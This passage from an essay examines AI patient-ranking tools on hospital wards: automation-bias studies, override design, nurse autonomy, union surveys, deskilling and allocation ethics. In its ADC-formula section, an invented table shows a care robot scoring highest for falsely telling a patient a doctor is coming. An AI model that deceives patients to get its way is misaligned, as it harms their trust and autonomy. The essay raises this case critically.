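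Rejecting a good recommendation may do no harm. "Good" in this experiment meant close to what experienced resource nurses had done, and there is often more than one sensible room for a patient. In the example of the four beds, rejecting a good order is harmless if the nurse's own order is just as good, but harmful if the program correctly ranked the man in bed 3 as needing her immediately and she went to replace an empty water jug instead.

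The calculation also assumes that nurses are equally careful with both programs, which is unlikely. If a nurse finds that nearly all her overrides were unnecessary, she may sensibly check less often and spend the time on patients. But her catch rate will then fall just as the remaining errors become harder to anticipate.

### Errors that are rare or look reasonable

A mammography experiment suggests that early correct recommendations can lead people to trust later wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy of very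 experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Even here, almost a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. Errors that occur five times in a thousand are much harder to study, because researchers would need about 10,000 recommendations to observe 50 of them. None of the experiments discussed here studied errors this rare, so nobody can apply their catch rates to a very reliable program.

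The night nurse would notice if the robot sent her to an empty bed, but she could miss a subtler error. For example, the robot might list bed 12 last, after beds 3, 7 and 9, while the man in it was bleeding internally. The order would look like one a sensible colleague might suggest, and the screen would lack the information that showed it was wrong.

The list can also keep the nurse from finding evidence that it is wrong. She could catch the mistake by looking at the man in bed 12 again, but the list puts him last. She may have to visit a patient to check the order of visits, whereas she can check a drug dose against the prescription before giving it.

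### Predictions about deteriorating patients

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested a task much closer to the night nurse's. In their study, described in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. Participants saw patient data alone, with an AI-predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. They rated their concern for each patient on a ten-point scale.

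The study measured how well participants' concern separated patients who had an emergency from those who didn't. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

To see what a loss of more than 100% means, suppose a nurse without AI rates her concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% deterioration would close it, and a 120% deterioration would leave her slightly more concerned about the safe patients than the emergencies. If she then visited patients in order of concern, she would tend to see the safe ones first.

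Misleading predictions made participants misjudge even some cases that nurses handled well alone. Morey and colleagues had expected the strengths of nurses and the algorithm to complement each other, since the algorithm struggled with those cases. The researchers found no sign that participants had stopped trying or consciously handed over the decision. The prediction seems to have changed how participants read the same vital signs.

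This result is much worse than the labour-ward experiment's, though the two measures aren't directly comparable because a shift in concern isn't the same as accepting a recommendation. The difference in tasks could also explain much of the gap. Participants in the labour-ward simulation could see on the screen that a room was occupied, but nobody can see as directly from a chart that a patient is about to collapse.

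Most participants were undergraduates, and the analysis accounted for their varying clinical experience. They also had no patient to look at. A nurse on a ward can go to the bedside, which should help her notice a wrong prediction, unless she has already decided from the prediction that she doesn't need to go.

### Explanations, training and too many alerts

Having the program give its reasons, so that nurses can spot poor ones, may not help them catch wrong recommendations. In Morey and colleagues' experiment, adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the solid red bar showing the prediction overwhelmed whatever effect the notes had. The notes might have had more effect beside a less prominent bar, but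 the experiment can't show that.

People who read X-rays did better in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's verdict and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, though for students the fall was 9.6 points. Giving an answer first may have protected them a little, because changing it takes a deliberate step, but the images and readers differ too much from those in the mammography experiment to be sure. A ward could easily test the idea by having nurses choose their next patient before opening the list.

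Wrong AI recommendations can mislead even clinicians who have been trained in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into its suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the physicians, who scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning than the others. The study took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, according to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors without eliminating it.

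A hospital can't find out whether nurses will catch errors by asking whether they trust the system. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. They may have had doubts that weren't strong enough to act on, or no easy way to check them. The result doesn't hold everywhere, since the same paper cites an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on themselves and made little use of AI advice, regardless of its quality.

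Nurses' confidence is also a poor guide to whether a recommendation is wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were 62.5% accurate when an AI aid suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. Their confidence didn't rise and fall with the aid's accuracy. A rule that nurses should override the robot whenever they feel sure it is wrong would therefore miss some errors, because a wrong recommendation can convince them.

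Too many alerts push nurses towards the opposite error. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, and classed 26.8% as tending to trust AI too much and 32.2% as resistant to it. Of the factors measured, alert fatigue had the strongest link with the intention to override. The resistant nurses also felt least safe speaking up in their teams. Perhaps nurses who can't complain about a bad alert learn to ignore alerts, but a survey at a single point in time can't establish this. The survey also measured nurses' intentions rather than their actions.

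Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess each alert even if they doubt it, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. These nurses may recognise every false alarm and still see their patients in the wrong order, because they discover the mistake only after the visit.

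### What a working override needs

Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse whose charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids after a sepsis alert, refused. He had examined the patient and seen a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He knew her kidneys weren't coping and the extra fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway. A doctor who overheard ordered dopamine instead, which could raise the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid. This is Hart's account, and the hospital said it couldn't comment on the case.

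Hart caught the problem because he had time to examine the patient, saw something the alert didn't account for, and understood what it meant. He was also willing to refuse, but he lacked the authority to settle the matter, and the override took effect only because a doctor happened to be within earshot. If he had objected at ten past three, with the nearest doctor two floors away, there might have been a long argument, or the patient might have been given the fluids.

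Of the things nurses need to catch a wrong recommendation, time is probably the one they most often lack. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* cites several authors who worry that clinicians will rely too heavily on AI when they are rushed or overworked. A ranked list is also most attractive on those shifts. A hospital that introduces a list to save nurses' time therefore has to leave some of that time for checking.

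The nurse also needs information that doesn't come from the same source as the recommendation. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* notes that pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen through the skin, give readings that are too high in some patients with darker skin. A program that uses such a reading may rank the patient too low. If the nurse checks the ranking against the same reading, the two will agree and she will be wrongly reassured. Watching how hard the patient is breathing would be a more independent check.

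*Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nurses generally lack systematic training in how AI recommendations arise and how to interpret them. It cites nursing students who could operate a tool well but struggled to explain the basis of its advice. That training is worth having, but Hart caught the danger because he knew about kidneys and fluids. Nurses who rarely rank patients themselves may lose some of that clinical skill over the years, and with it the ability to supervise the machine.

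A nurse who sees that a recommendation is wrong needs to be able to change the order of patients first and explain afterwards, at least when a delay could harm someone and the change is easy to reverse. If only a doctor can overrule the recommendation, the nurse has to find one and persuade them before anything changes.

Finally, managers shouldn't penalise a nurse just because the program turns out to have been right. In the worked example, 71% of overrides rejected good advice, although the nurses caught 44 of the 50 errors. A manager who reviewed only the overrides would conclude that these nurses were usually wrong and might tell them to stop overriding the program. With the better program, about 96% of overrides would look mistaken. Managers can reasonably ask a nurse for her reasons, especially if she rejects nearly every recommendation, but they should judge those reasons by what she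 could have known at the time.

Override logs also leave out the errors that nurses accept without noticing. To find those, a hospital could run simulated shifts in which a few wrong lists appear among many good ones, and count how often nurses follow the wrong lists and reject the good ones. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together in this way, on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly, and keeping the results for each level of performance separate. An overall average could look excellent even if nurses missed nearly every rare, serious error.

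## Professional autonomy, and what nurses say they would hand over

An override lets the night nurse correct the robot's list one visit at a time. If she thinks the program gives falls too little weight, she can go to bed 7 first tonight and again tomorrow, but the weights stay the same until someone with authority over them changes them. Professional autonomy, a profession's recognised authority to decide matters within its competence, covers the weights as well as individual visits. A hospital can respect it by allowing overrides and still ignore it when setting the weights.

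### Her own patients and the rules of the ward

In *Strategies for Enhancing Autonomy and Control Over Nursing Practice* (2010), Marla Weston distinguishes autonomy from control over nursing practice. She uses "autonomy" to mean nurses' ability to act on their own knowledge and judgement when caring for patients, within existing rules. She uses "control over nursing practice" to mean their ability to shape those rules, including policies and staffing matters that affect care.

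If a software company sets the weights and the list is only advice, the night nurse keeps her autonomy in Weston's sense but has no control over the rule. If the ward's nurses vote on the weights and the hospital then forbids changes during a shift, the nurses control the rule, but she loses that autonomy.

Acuity software is a less obvious case. It estimates from patient records how ill each patient is and how many hours of nursing a ward needs, but it leaves the order of visits to the nurse. Suppose it estimates that a ward of 24 patients needs 5 hours of nursing per patient per day, and the nurses would say 5.5. The difference is 12 hours, or one nurse's long shift. If the ward is staffed to the software's estimate, it has one nurse fewer for that shift, and the others are more likely to have to choose which of two patients to see first.

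Weston also distinguishes giving an opinion from making the decision. Many hospitals set up nurses' councils, she writes, but leave the final say with managers. UCLA Health's *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* describes a hospital group that has collected 15,000 nurse surveys since 2021 to check its acuity tool every year. These surveys could give nurses a lot of influence, but by Weston's test, nurses have control only if they also choose what to change.

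Oshodi, Bruneau and colleagues (2019), in *Registered nurses’ perceptions and experiences of autonomy*, cite a third concept from Kramer and colleagues, job or work autonomy, which consists of group decisions on a unit about how to organise the day and which tasks come first. On this view, setting priorities belongs partly to the team.

In 2013, Oshodi and colleagues interviewed 48 nurses at two English hospitals, who mostly thought of autonomy as something they had on their own ward. American nurses, by contrast, reportedly connect it with sitting on hospital committees. One English ward manager described autonomous nurses as "not being told what they need to do first", which is what a robot with a compulsory list would tell them. The interviews lasted only 6 to 18 minutes, so they can't have gone into much depth. But if these nurses are typical, they would probably object at once if a hospital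 made the robot's list compulsory, though they might not object if it let a supplier choose the weights used to rank patients.

### The encroachment argument

One objection is that hospitals shouldn't let a robot decide the order in which a nurse sees patients, because that decision is part of the nurse's professional authority and taking that authority away is wrong.

Nurses already accept much direction about who comes first. Triage nurses follow the Emergency Severity Index, ward nurses call for help at set NEWS2 totals, and resource nurses decide who looks after whom. Nursing researchers don't generally think such rules end autonomy. *A qualitative exploration of how nurses experience autonomy in professional roles* describes professional autonomy as independent decision-making in line with practice standards and the law, and *Work autonomy and its associated factors among nurses working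 in South Gondar* adds that it doesn't mean working without accountability, rules or procedures. If nurses can follow a printed rule and keep their autonomy, they should also keep it when a robot displays the same rule.

A defender of the argument can reply that the existing rules leave room for judgement, while a complete, compulsory list of visits does not. The triage index relies on the nurse to recognise a high-risk situation, and a professional's concern can override NEWS2. The resource nurse also differs from a program because she is a colleague who knows the ward, and a nurse she assigns to both beds 3 and 12 can go to the desk and argue with her.

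These replies work only against a list that nobody on the ward can change. A hospital can instead make the list advisory and let someone on the ward change it. The second premise is therefore false for a robot that only suggests an order, unless lack of time or fear of a manager makes nurses treat the suggestion as an instruction.

A program can also take authority from the individual nurse and leave it, in some sense, with her profession. The Boston labour-ward program learned its rule by fitting a decision tree to the choices of seven resource nurses. Anyone who had to follow it would be following the combined habits of experienced colleagues, which is hardly outside interference. But none of the seven chose the combined rule, and nurses have no say in it unless they can revise it.

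The usual argument for the third premise, that removing the authority is wrong, is that patients do better when nurses have autonomy. Oshodi and colleagues cite a study of 570 American hospitals in which patients had a lower risk of dying within 30 days if their hospital promoted nurse autonomy. Weston cites research that found lower mortality in hospitals with better care environments, including more autonomy and control, after allowing for staffing and nurses' education. Hospitals that trust their nurses probably do other things well too, so autonomy may explain only part of the difference. Kramer and colleagues warn that nobody can determine the effect of autonomy on patients while researchers use the word for several different things. None of this evidence isolates the effect of having the authority to choose whom to visit first.

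Suppose nurses' authority to decide whom to see first is justified only by its benefit to patients. If a trial found that patients came to less harm when nurses followed the program's order without exception, nurses would no longer have a justification for keeping that authority.

A program that is better on average could still misjudge an individual patient, so it might be best for nurses to follow its list but be free to depart from it. That works only if their departures do more good than harm, which hospitals can't assume. Losing autonomy could also harm patients indirectly. Weston reports lower turnover and less burnout where nurses have more autonomy and control, and patients suffer if experienced nurses leave. A short trial might not detect this harm. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* adds that autonomy helps intensive-care staff react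 quickly when a patient changes, equipment fails or a colleague is missing. Staff could lose that flexibility if a hospital heavily standardised their work to make its AI perform reliably.

Another reply is that autonomy matters to nurses themselves, whatever it does for patients. A skilled nurse has a worse job if she spends all night following somebody else's list instead of making her own. That loss is real, but it can hardly justify a slower response to a dying patient. It is a stronger reason to let nurses choose when two orders of visits are about equally safe, which is probably common, because the hospital then gains little by insisting on one.

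### Sixteen nurses in Singapore

How much this matters in practice depends partly on which decisions nurses want to keep. In 2023 and 2024, Tan and colleagues interviewed 16 registered nurses on four general medical wards in Singapore for 60 to 90 minutes each. All were women aged 21 to 32, and 15 had five years' experience or less. They knew robots mainly from demonstrations, videos and the hospital's small trials.

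These nurses would happily hand over lifting and turning patients, transport, and fetching things such as water. One wanted to ask a robot for information, as she might ask Siri, instead of searching for it. They didn't want robots to replace nurses' judgement or human touch, and one found the idea of a robot counsellor "a bit weird". They also didn't assume that a robot would save time, and one asked whether it would be a helping hand or extra work.

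The interviews didn't focus on ordering patients, so we can't tell from them whether these nurses would accept a ranked list. The nurses did imagine a robot meeting simple requests immediately while they dealt with more urgent needs. That robot would shorten a nurse's list by handling the water jugs, and she would put the remaining tasks in order herself.

### Thirty-eight nurses in Istanbul

Intensive-care nurses in Istanbul discussed situations closer to the question of who decides which patient comes first. Between April and June 2026, Sengul and colleagues held seven Zoom focus groups, each with five or six nurses, recruited from one private and one public hospital. The nurses discussed five invented situations, including a disagreement within a team and an AI recommendation that was persuasive but misleading. Of the 38 nurses, 35 (92.1%) had never or only rarely used AI for problems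 in intensive care.

The nurses would hand over documentation, transport, reminders and the calculation of drug doses. One said a robot shouldn't give medicines at all at present, another wouldn't let it into a patient's room without him, and a third wouldn't trust AI with children, because even a tiny mistake could kill a child. Letting a machine calculate a dose is probably more acceptable than letting it give one because a nurse can check the calculation before the drug reaches the patient.

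One nurse imagined AI drawing her attention to something minor while her patient's circulation was failing, and said she should never turn to the less important problem. Another wanted a robot to ask before acting so that she could approve or refuse, which is about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Several connected this authority with blame, because they expected to be held responsible for any harm that followed from a recommendation.

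The study shows what these nurses expect of themselves more than what they would do. They were young, with an average age of 28, and all worked in one city, Istanbul. It is also easy to tell a group of colleagues that you check everything. In Morey and colleagues' experiment, the participants who were swayed by misleading predictions didn't seem to have knowingly handed over the decision either. The nurses might do better than those participants with a patient in front of them, but a discussion of scenarios can't show whether they would.

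### What goes with the simple tasks

Nurses in both studies would hand over physical and routine work more readily than judgement, but the two are hard to separate. *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* (2022) describes focus groups with 16 German nurses about a planned robot for turning and holding bedridden patients. One nurse pointed out that if the robot turned a patient with a wound, the nurse might not see the wound, and the robot couldn't tell her about it as a colleague would.

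A nurse can learn about a patient even by fetching water. The night nurse worries about the man in bed 12 partly because he was chatty at midnight and now he isn't. If a robot had brought his water at midnight, she might not have known that, and at ten past three she would have seen only a quiet man. A hospital that gives such errands to robots may need to make sure nurses still have reasons to look in on patients who aren't asking for anything.

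Nurses also can't assume that the time they save will go to patients. One of the German nurses expected pressure to use the robot just because the employer had paid a lot for it. Six of the eight patients and relatives in the same study brought up the staffing ratio, and participants worried that an employer might count the robot as a caregiver. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) reports that Montefiore, a hospital group in the Bronx, laid off twelve nurses who reviewed patients' need for care and insurance coverage. The nurses had spent a few months using a program that processes the paperwork, and they felt that AI had replaced them. Montefiore denies this and calls the program nonclinical.

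### Where nurses rank help with priorities

Nursing Catalyst's *What RNs Think about AI* has more direct evidence on help with setting priorities, from a 2024 survey of 403 American bedside nurses who ranked possible uses of AI. Dictating notes came first, translating care plans into language the patient can read second, and sepsis alerts third. Recommending care tasks according to how ill patients are came fourth, distributing tasks among the team fifth, and scheduling last. The nurses ranked help with paperwork above help with priorities, even when the nurse would keep the final decision. However, a nurse could rank task recommendations fourth and still be glad to have them.

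Overall, 28% of the nurses supported using AI to automate some nursing work, 34% were neutral and 38% were opposed. Union members were as likely to support it as other nurses. Nursing Catalyst, a publication for hospital executives, describes nurses as more ambivalent than opposed, although more nurses were opposed than neutral. Support rose to 52% after the nurses read facts selected by the researchers about staffing, workload and sample outcomes. This suggests that many nurses are open to persuasion, but it doesn't show whether the tools are good.

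Some nurses who have used AI triage tools like the uniform standards that others object to. In *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, Chinese nurses with experience of AI triage said that it reduced the effects of tiredness and of differences in experience. One valued it for applying the same preset standards no matter who used it or when. It is sensible to want that consistency, given how much undertriage varied between the Californian emergency departments.

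A triage program might even increase a new nurse's autonomy. Weston treats competence as the foundation of autonomy, and a nurse who doesn't know the risks of a patient's diabetes tablets can't use her authority well. If the program points out those risks and she can still choose another triage level, she may be better able to decide for herself.

Nurses who use AI also tend to trust it more. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports a survey in which 53% of nurses who used AI trusted it for patient care, compared with 12% of nurses who didn't use it. Good experiences with AI could explain the gap, but so could habit, or nurses who distrust AI avoiding it when they can.

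Managers have their own reasons to favour these systems. UCLA Health introduced its acuity tool to reduce documentation and to show in real time how much work each patient needs, and leaders at HCA value the hours that automatic rostering saves them. A ward manager could also use an acuity figure to argue for an extra nurse, if she and her staff believe it.

### The union's objections

Many nurses don't believe it, according to National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) traces the union's opposition to earlier disputes over electronic records, such as the system Kaiser introduced in 2004. The union accepts that AI might help nurses but opposes its current use more strongly than most American unions, which tend to ask for workers' involvement without rejecting the technology.

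The union objects that acuity software can make short staffing worse. The software depends on up-to-date records, but nurses on a short-staffed ward write their notes late. The software then rates patients as less ill than they are, the hospital sends too few nurses, and the notes fall further behind. The union also says that automatic handover reports, which pass information from one shift to the next, leave out important facts. One of its vice-presidents had seen reports that failed to mention that a patient had Covid-19 or an extremely weak immune system.

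More than 2,300 nurses answered the union's survey between January and March 2024, and 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The union reports several other results only for nurses whose workplaces use the technology in question.

| Nurses whose workplace uses | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acuity software (half of all respondents) | Its rating doesn't match their own assessment | 69% |
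| Automatic handover reports (about 12%) | The reports don't match their assessment | 48% |
| Scores that predict outcomes, complications or discharge | They can't change the scores | 40% |
| Devices that record images and sound for assessments | They can't change the resulting assessments | 29% |

About 35% of all respondents reported a mismatch with acuity software, and about 6% reported one with handover reports. The union didn't explain in its announcement how it chose the nurses or what share of them replied, so the figures can't be generalized to all American nurses. A mismatch doesn't show whether the nurse or the system was right, and the union didn't report how often mismatches occurred or how large they were.

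The 40% who can't change a predictive score may still have authority over their patients. A nurse who can't edit a patient's risk score, for example, may still be free to visit that patient first. But if the hospital also uses the score to decide how many nurses to send, that freedom won't get her another colleague.

The union sometimes claims more than the evidence supports. At a briefing reported in Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*, union representative Michelle Mahon said no tool comes close to a registered nurse in predicting that a patient will deteriorate. Research on that comparison is thin, and in the CONCERN trial fewer patients died on units where a program passed on nurses' concerns. But the union's demand for a say in the tools doesn't depend on nurses always being more accurate. 404 Media quotes a call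 for workers and unions to be "empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed in the workplace". In Weston's terms, this is a demand for control over practice, which an override button at the bedside wouldn't satisfy. The American Nurses Association (2026), a professional body, makes a milder demand for nurse-led guardrails.

### Does early use of AI triage erode skill?

Joe-Ann Fergus, executive director of the Massachusetts Nurses Association, told Truthdig that newer clinicians were already losing skills where hospitals had introduced AI for triage, and that the risk was higher the earlier they started using it. She may well be right, since union officials hear from many wards, but she offered no figures, and her union was in a contract dispute with the state's largest hospital network at the time.

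The mechanism she describes is plausible. *Ontological deskilling*, which discusses physicians, explains that when a machine takes over a task, people lose chances to repeat it, correct their mistakes and consolidate what they have learned. Their work also shifts to monitoring the machine. A nurse who chooses a triage level herself has to ask what could be wrong with the patient. If the program shows its level first, she may only ask whether that level looks reasonable. An experienced nurse could get worse at triage this way, and a beginner might never learn it.

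The clearest measurement comes from a study described in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. The endoscopists in the study had used AI extensively to spot adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. When they worked without it, their detection rate was 22%, compared with 28% before, a fall of about a fifth. Other things may have changed between the two periods, including the patients.

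The result makes Fergus's worry more credible but doesn't confirm it for nurses. Spotting a growth on a screen is mainly a visual skill, whereas a triage nurse also has to decide what to ask. The fall occurred among doctors who had already learned to work without AI, so it is weak evidence about people who start with it. Beginners could do worse because they never practise alone, or better because they see good decisions from the program every day. No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for triage nurses.

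A hospital could test fairly cheaply whether early use of a triage program weakens nurses' own judgment. Half its new triage nurses would use the program from the first day and the other half only after six months, and a year later all of them would be tested on simulated patients without it. If the early users did worse, the hospital could have nurses record their own triage level before seeing the program's suggestion. They would then keep practising and be better prepared if the system went down.

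## Whose values decide who comes first

A hospital with skilled nurses and a very accurate program would still need a priority rule. Suppose the program could predict with certainty that if the nurse on the invented night shift goes to bed 7 first, the man in bed 3 will spend two more days in hospital, and that if she goes to bed 3 first, the woman in bed 7 will break her wrist. Somebody would still have to decide which outcome is worse. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) make the same point about organs, vaccines and intensive-care beds in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*. A doctor can estimate from medical facts how long someone will live after a transplant, but they write that there are "no value-free medical criteria for allocation".

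### Five rules for the same four beds

Five rules come up often in arguments about scarce care. The greatest-need rule prioritizes the patient in the worst condition, and the greatest-benefit rule prioritizes the patient a visit would help most. First come, first served follows the order in which needs arose. Equal attention gives every patient the same amount of the nurse's time, and a lottery gives each patient the same chance of the next visit.

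To apply equal attention, suppose the nurse has spent 40 minutes so far this shift with the patient in bed 3, 30 with the patient in bed 7, 15 with the patient in bed 9 and only 5 with the patient in bed 12, who seemed well.

| Rule | First visit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest need | Bed 3 | He has the highest early warning score |
| Greatest benefit | Bed 7 | One minute may prevent a fracture |
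| First come, first served | Bed 9 | The antibiotic was due at two o'clock |
| Equal attention | Bed 12 | He has had the least of her time |
| Lottery | Any bed | Each has one chance in four |

The order in which patients are seen depends on how staff measure need, even if a hospital follows the seemingly obvious rule of putting the greatest need first. For example, a man in bed 3 could come first if staff go by early warning score, a woman in bed 7 if they go by how soon each patient will come to harm, and a man in bed 12 if they go by the nurse's own worry.

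Persad and colleagues reject treating the sickest first when allocating organs. If the sickest patient always gets the liver, a healthier one with progressive liver disease keeps getting worse, and there may be no liver when his turn comes. They say the rule makes sense when scarcity is temporary, and a busy nurse will probably be free again in ten minutes. On a short-staffed ward, though, the shortage of time for helping people walk is more or less permanent. A man who needs a walk is rarely the sickest patient, so he keeps having to wait, and after a week in bed he may be too weak to go home.

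Putting the greatest benefit first avoids sending the nurse to someone she can't help, but someone has to choose how to measure benefit. Persad and colleagues compare saving one 20-year-old, who might live another 60 years, with saving three 70-year-olds, who might live another 10 years each. Counting lives favours the three older people, while counting years favours the 20-year-old by 60 to 30. They find it unclear how to weigh the two, and recommend a system that combines priority for younger people who have not yet lived a complete life with prognosis, the number of lives saved and a lottery. Their argument concerns treatments that some people will die without, so it gives little reason to bring a younger patient's overdue antibiotic before an older patient's.

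Few of these writers defend first come, first served. Persad and colleagues object that it favours people who are well informed, travel quickly and have time to queue. On a ward, it would favour patients who can find the call bell. It also needs a starting time, and staff may not know when a patient began to feel ill. *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of COVID-19* also advises against the rule, and Bioethics Today's *Pandemic Justice* accepts it for cinema seats but prefers allocation by need for much of medicine.

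Equal attention and a lottery are different ways of treating patients as equals. Persad and colleagues argue that when a good can't be divided, as a liver can't, equality has to mean equal chances instead of equal amounts. A nurse can divide her night among patients but not her next visit, so she could share out her hours evenly and still need another way to choose whom to see at ten past three. Equal hours would be a strange aim, however, since the patient in bed 3 would be seen last just as he got worse. In the example, the rule gets her to bed 12 early only by luck.

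A lottery is quick and hard to corrupt, but three times out of four it would send the nurse to a bed other than 7. It makes more sense for breaking ties. If two patients have waited equally long for a wash and a program breaks ties by bed number, the patient in bed 12 will always come after the one in bed 9, though nobody chose that order. A random draw would at least share the waiting between them.

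Persad and colleagues conclude that no single principle is enough and that allocators have to combine several. A ward might put imminent serious harm first and need second, set a maximum wait for everything else, and draw lots to break ties. That seems to me a sensible starting point for most wards, but someone still has to decide what counts as serious harm and how long the maximum wait should be.

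### An unconscious patient and a demanding one

In North Carolina State University's *Mathematical Formula Tackles Complex Moral Decision-Making in AI*, Veljko Dubljević, a philosopher at the university, imagines a "carebot" that finds one patient unconscious and in urgent need, and another in less urgent need who demands that the robot treat him first. Dubljević also asks whether the robot should treat someone who can't consent.

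Most people would probably send the robot to the unconscious patient. Emergency staff normally treat unconscious people without waiting for consent, unless they know the patient has refused the treatment. The case is harder for a robot that takes requests in order, because the unconscious patient can't make one. A patient's demands may also be a symptom. A man who suddenly starts shouting could be in severe pain or newly confused, and so more ill than he looks.

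Dubljević thinks earlier attempts to program ethics into machines focused too much on outcomes. According to the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, which he developed with colleagues, people judge an action by the character and intentions of the person acting, the deed itself, and its results. Most people think lying is wrong, for example, but would accept a nurse's lie to a patient making obnoxious demands if it let her reach someone in more urgent need.

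Pflanzer, Traylor and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming*, turn the model into a formula.

moral value = w₁ × agent + w₂ × deed + w₃ × consequence

The program rates each part of a proposed action from 1 to 5. The programmer or user sets the weights, which add up to 1, and the action with the highest weighted total is the most desirable. The paper applies the formula to a collapsed building, not to the two patients, so the ratings below are invented, but both sets of weights come from the paper. Suppose the demanding man is holding the robot's arm. If the robot truthfully tells him to wait, he will hang on and delay help for the other patient, but he will let go if it falsely tells him that a doctor is on the way.

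| Action | Agent | Deed | Consequence | Total with 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | Total with 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth, then help the unconscious patient | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Lie, then help the unconscious patient | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Treat the demanding man first | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The formula ranks treating the demanding man first as the worst option with either set of weights, so it handles the easy part of the case. But the robot tells the truth with the first set and lies with the second. Whoever chose the weights has therefore decided, possibly without realising it, whether a hospital robot may lie to patients.

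The ratings are just as open to dispute. Pflanzer and colleagues call their ratings arbitrary and give no scale for them. In their example, a robot amputates a trapped person's leg to get two people out of the rubble. They rate the deed 4 whether or not the person consented, which many doctors would find hard to accept.

The robot also has to rate consequences before they happen. In the highest-scoring version of the rescue, it disobeys the injured person's order to leave, searches further and saves two more people, but it could not have known they were there. With the first set of weights, searching scores higher than obeying only if its consequences rate above 3.75. If saving everyone rates 5 and losing everyone rates 1, the robot would need to be about 69% sure of success with the first set of weights and 58% sure with the second. The paper acknowledges that a program would have to predict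 consequences as probabilities.

A fixed weighted sum may also fail to match how people judge. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, a study of judgements about drug misuse at work, found that the deed played the central role, while the agent and the consequences strengthened or weakened its effect. The formula adds the three parts, and both of its sets of weights favour consequences. People may well weigh the parts differently in a collapsed building than in an office, and if so, no single set of weights will suit a ward.

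A program that copied people's judgements perfectly might still be a poor guide. Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, sees promise in the ADC model but points out that it describes how people judge, not how they should. If most people are unfair to patients who shout, a program that copies them will be unfair too. *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) calls the model both descriptive and normative. A defender could add that its three parts correspond to three long-established ethical theories, but those theories don't determine how much weight each part should get.

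*Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* raises two objections to ethical guidance from AI in general. The first is that staff couldn't explain decisions based on an opaque program. The second is that if a program had enough authority to do its job, staff couldn't stop it when it was wrong. The ADC sum is easy to show to a nurse, which partly answers the first objection, though it may be unclear where the ratings come from. The second objection applies only if staff must follow the guidance.

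Dubljević and Daniel Shussett have since expressed the model in deontic logic, a logic of what someone ought to do. According to NC State's *How to Make ‘Smart City’ Technologies Behave Ethically* (2025), this could help a program distinguish legitimate requests from illegitimate ones. For example, a traffic system should give way to an ambulance, but not to a driver who has put flashing lights on his own car. In 2025, simulations were still the next step. The two patients are also harder to tell apart than the two vehicles, because the robot has to assess the shouting man before it can determine whether his demand is justified.

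### What a nurse owes a particular person

The five rules and the ADC formula are impartial, in that two patients with the same relevant facts have the same claim. The ethics of care, a family of moral theories about dependence and relationships, treats attention to a particular person as part of what a carer owes. Stokes and Palmer (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Nursing*, draw on three versions. Joan Tronto holds that care requires attentiveness, responsibility and competence, and then a response from the person who receives it. Virginia Held sees care as a relation between people that needs the right attitudes as well as the right actions. Vanlaere and Gastmans hold that caring confirms the dignity of both the carer and the person cared for.

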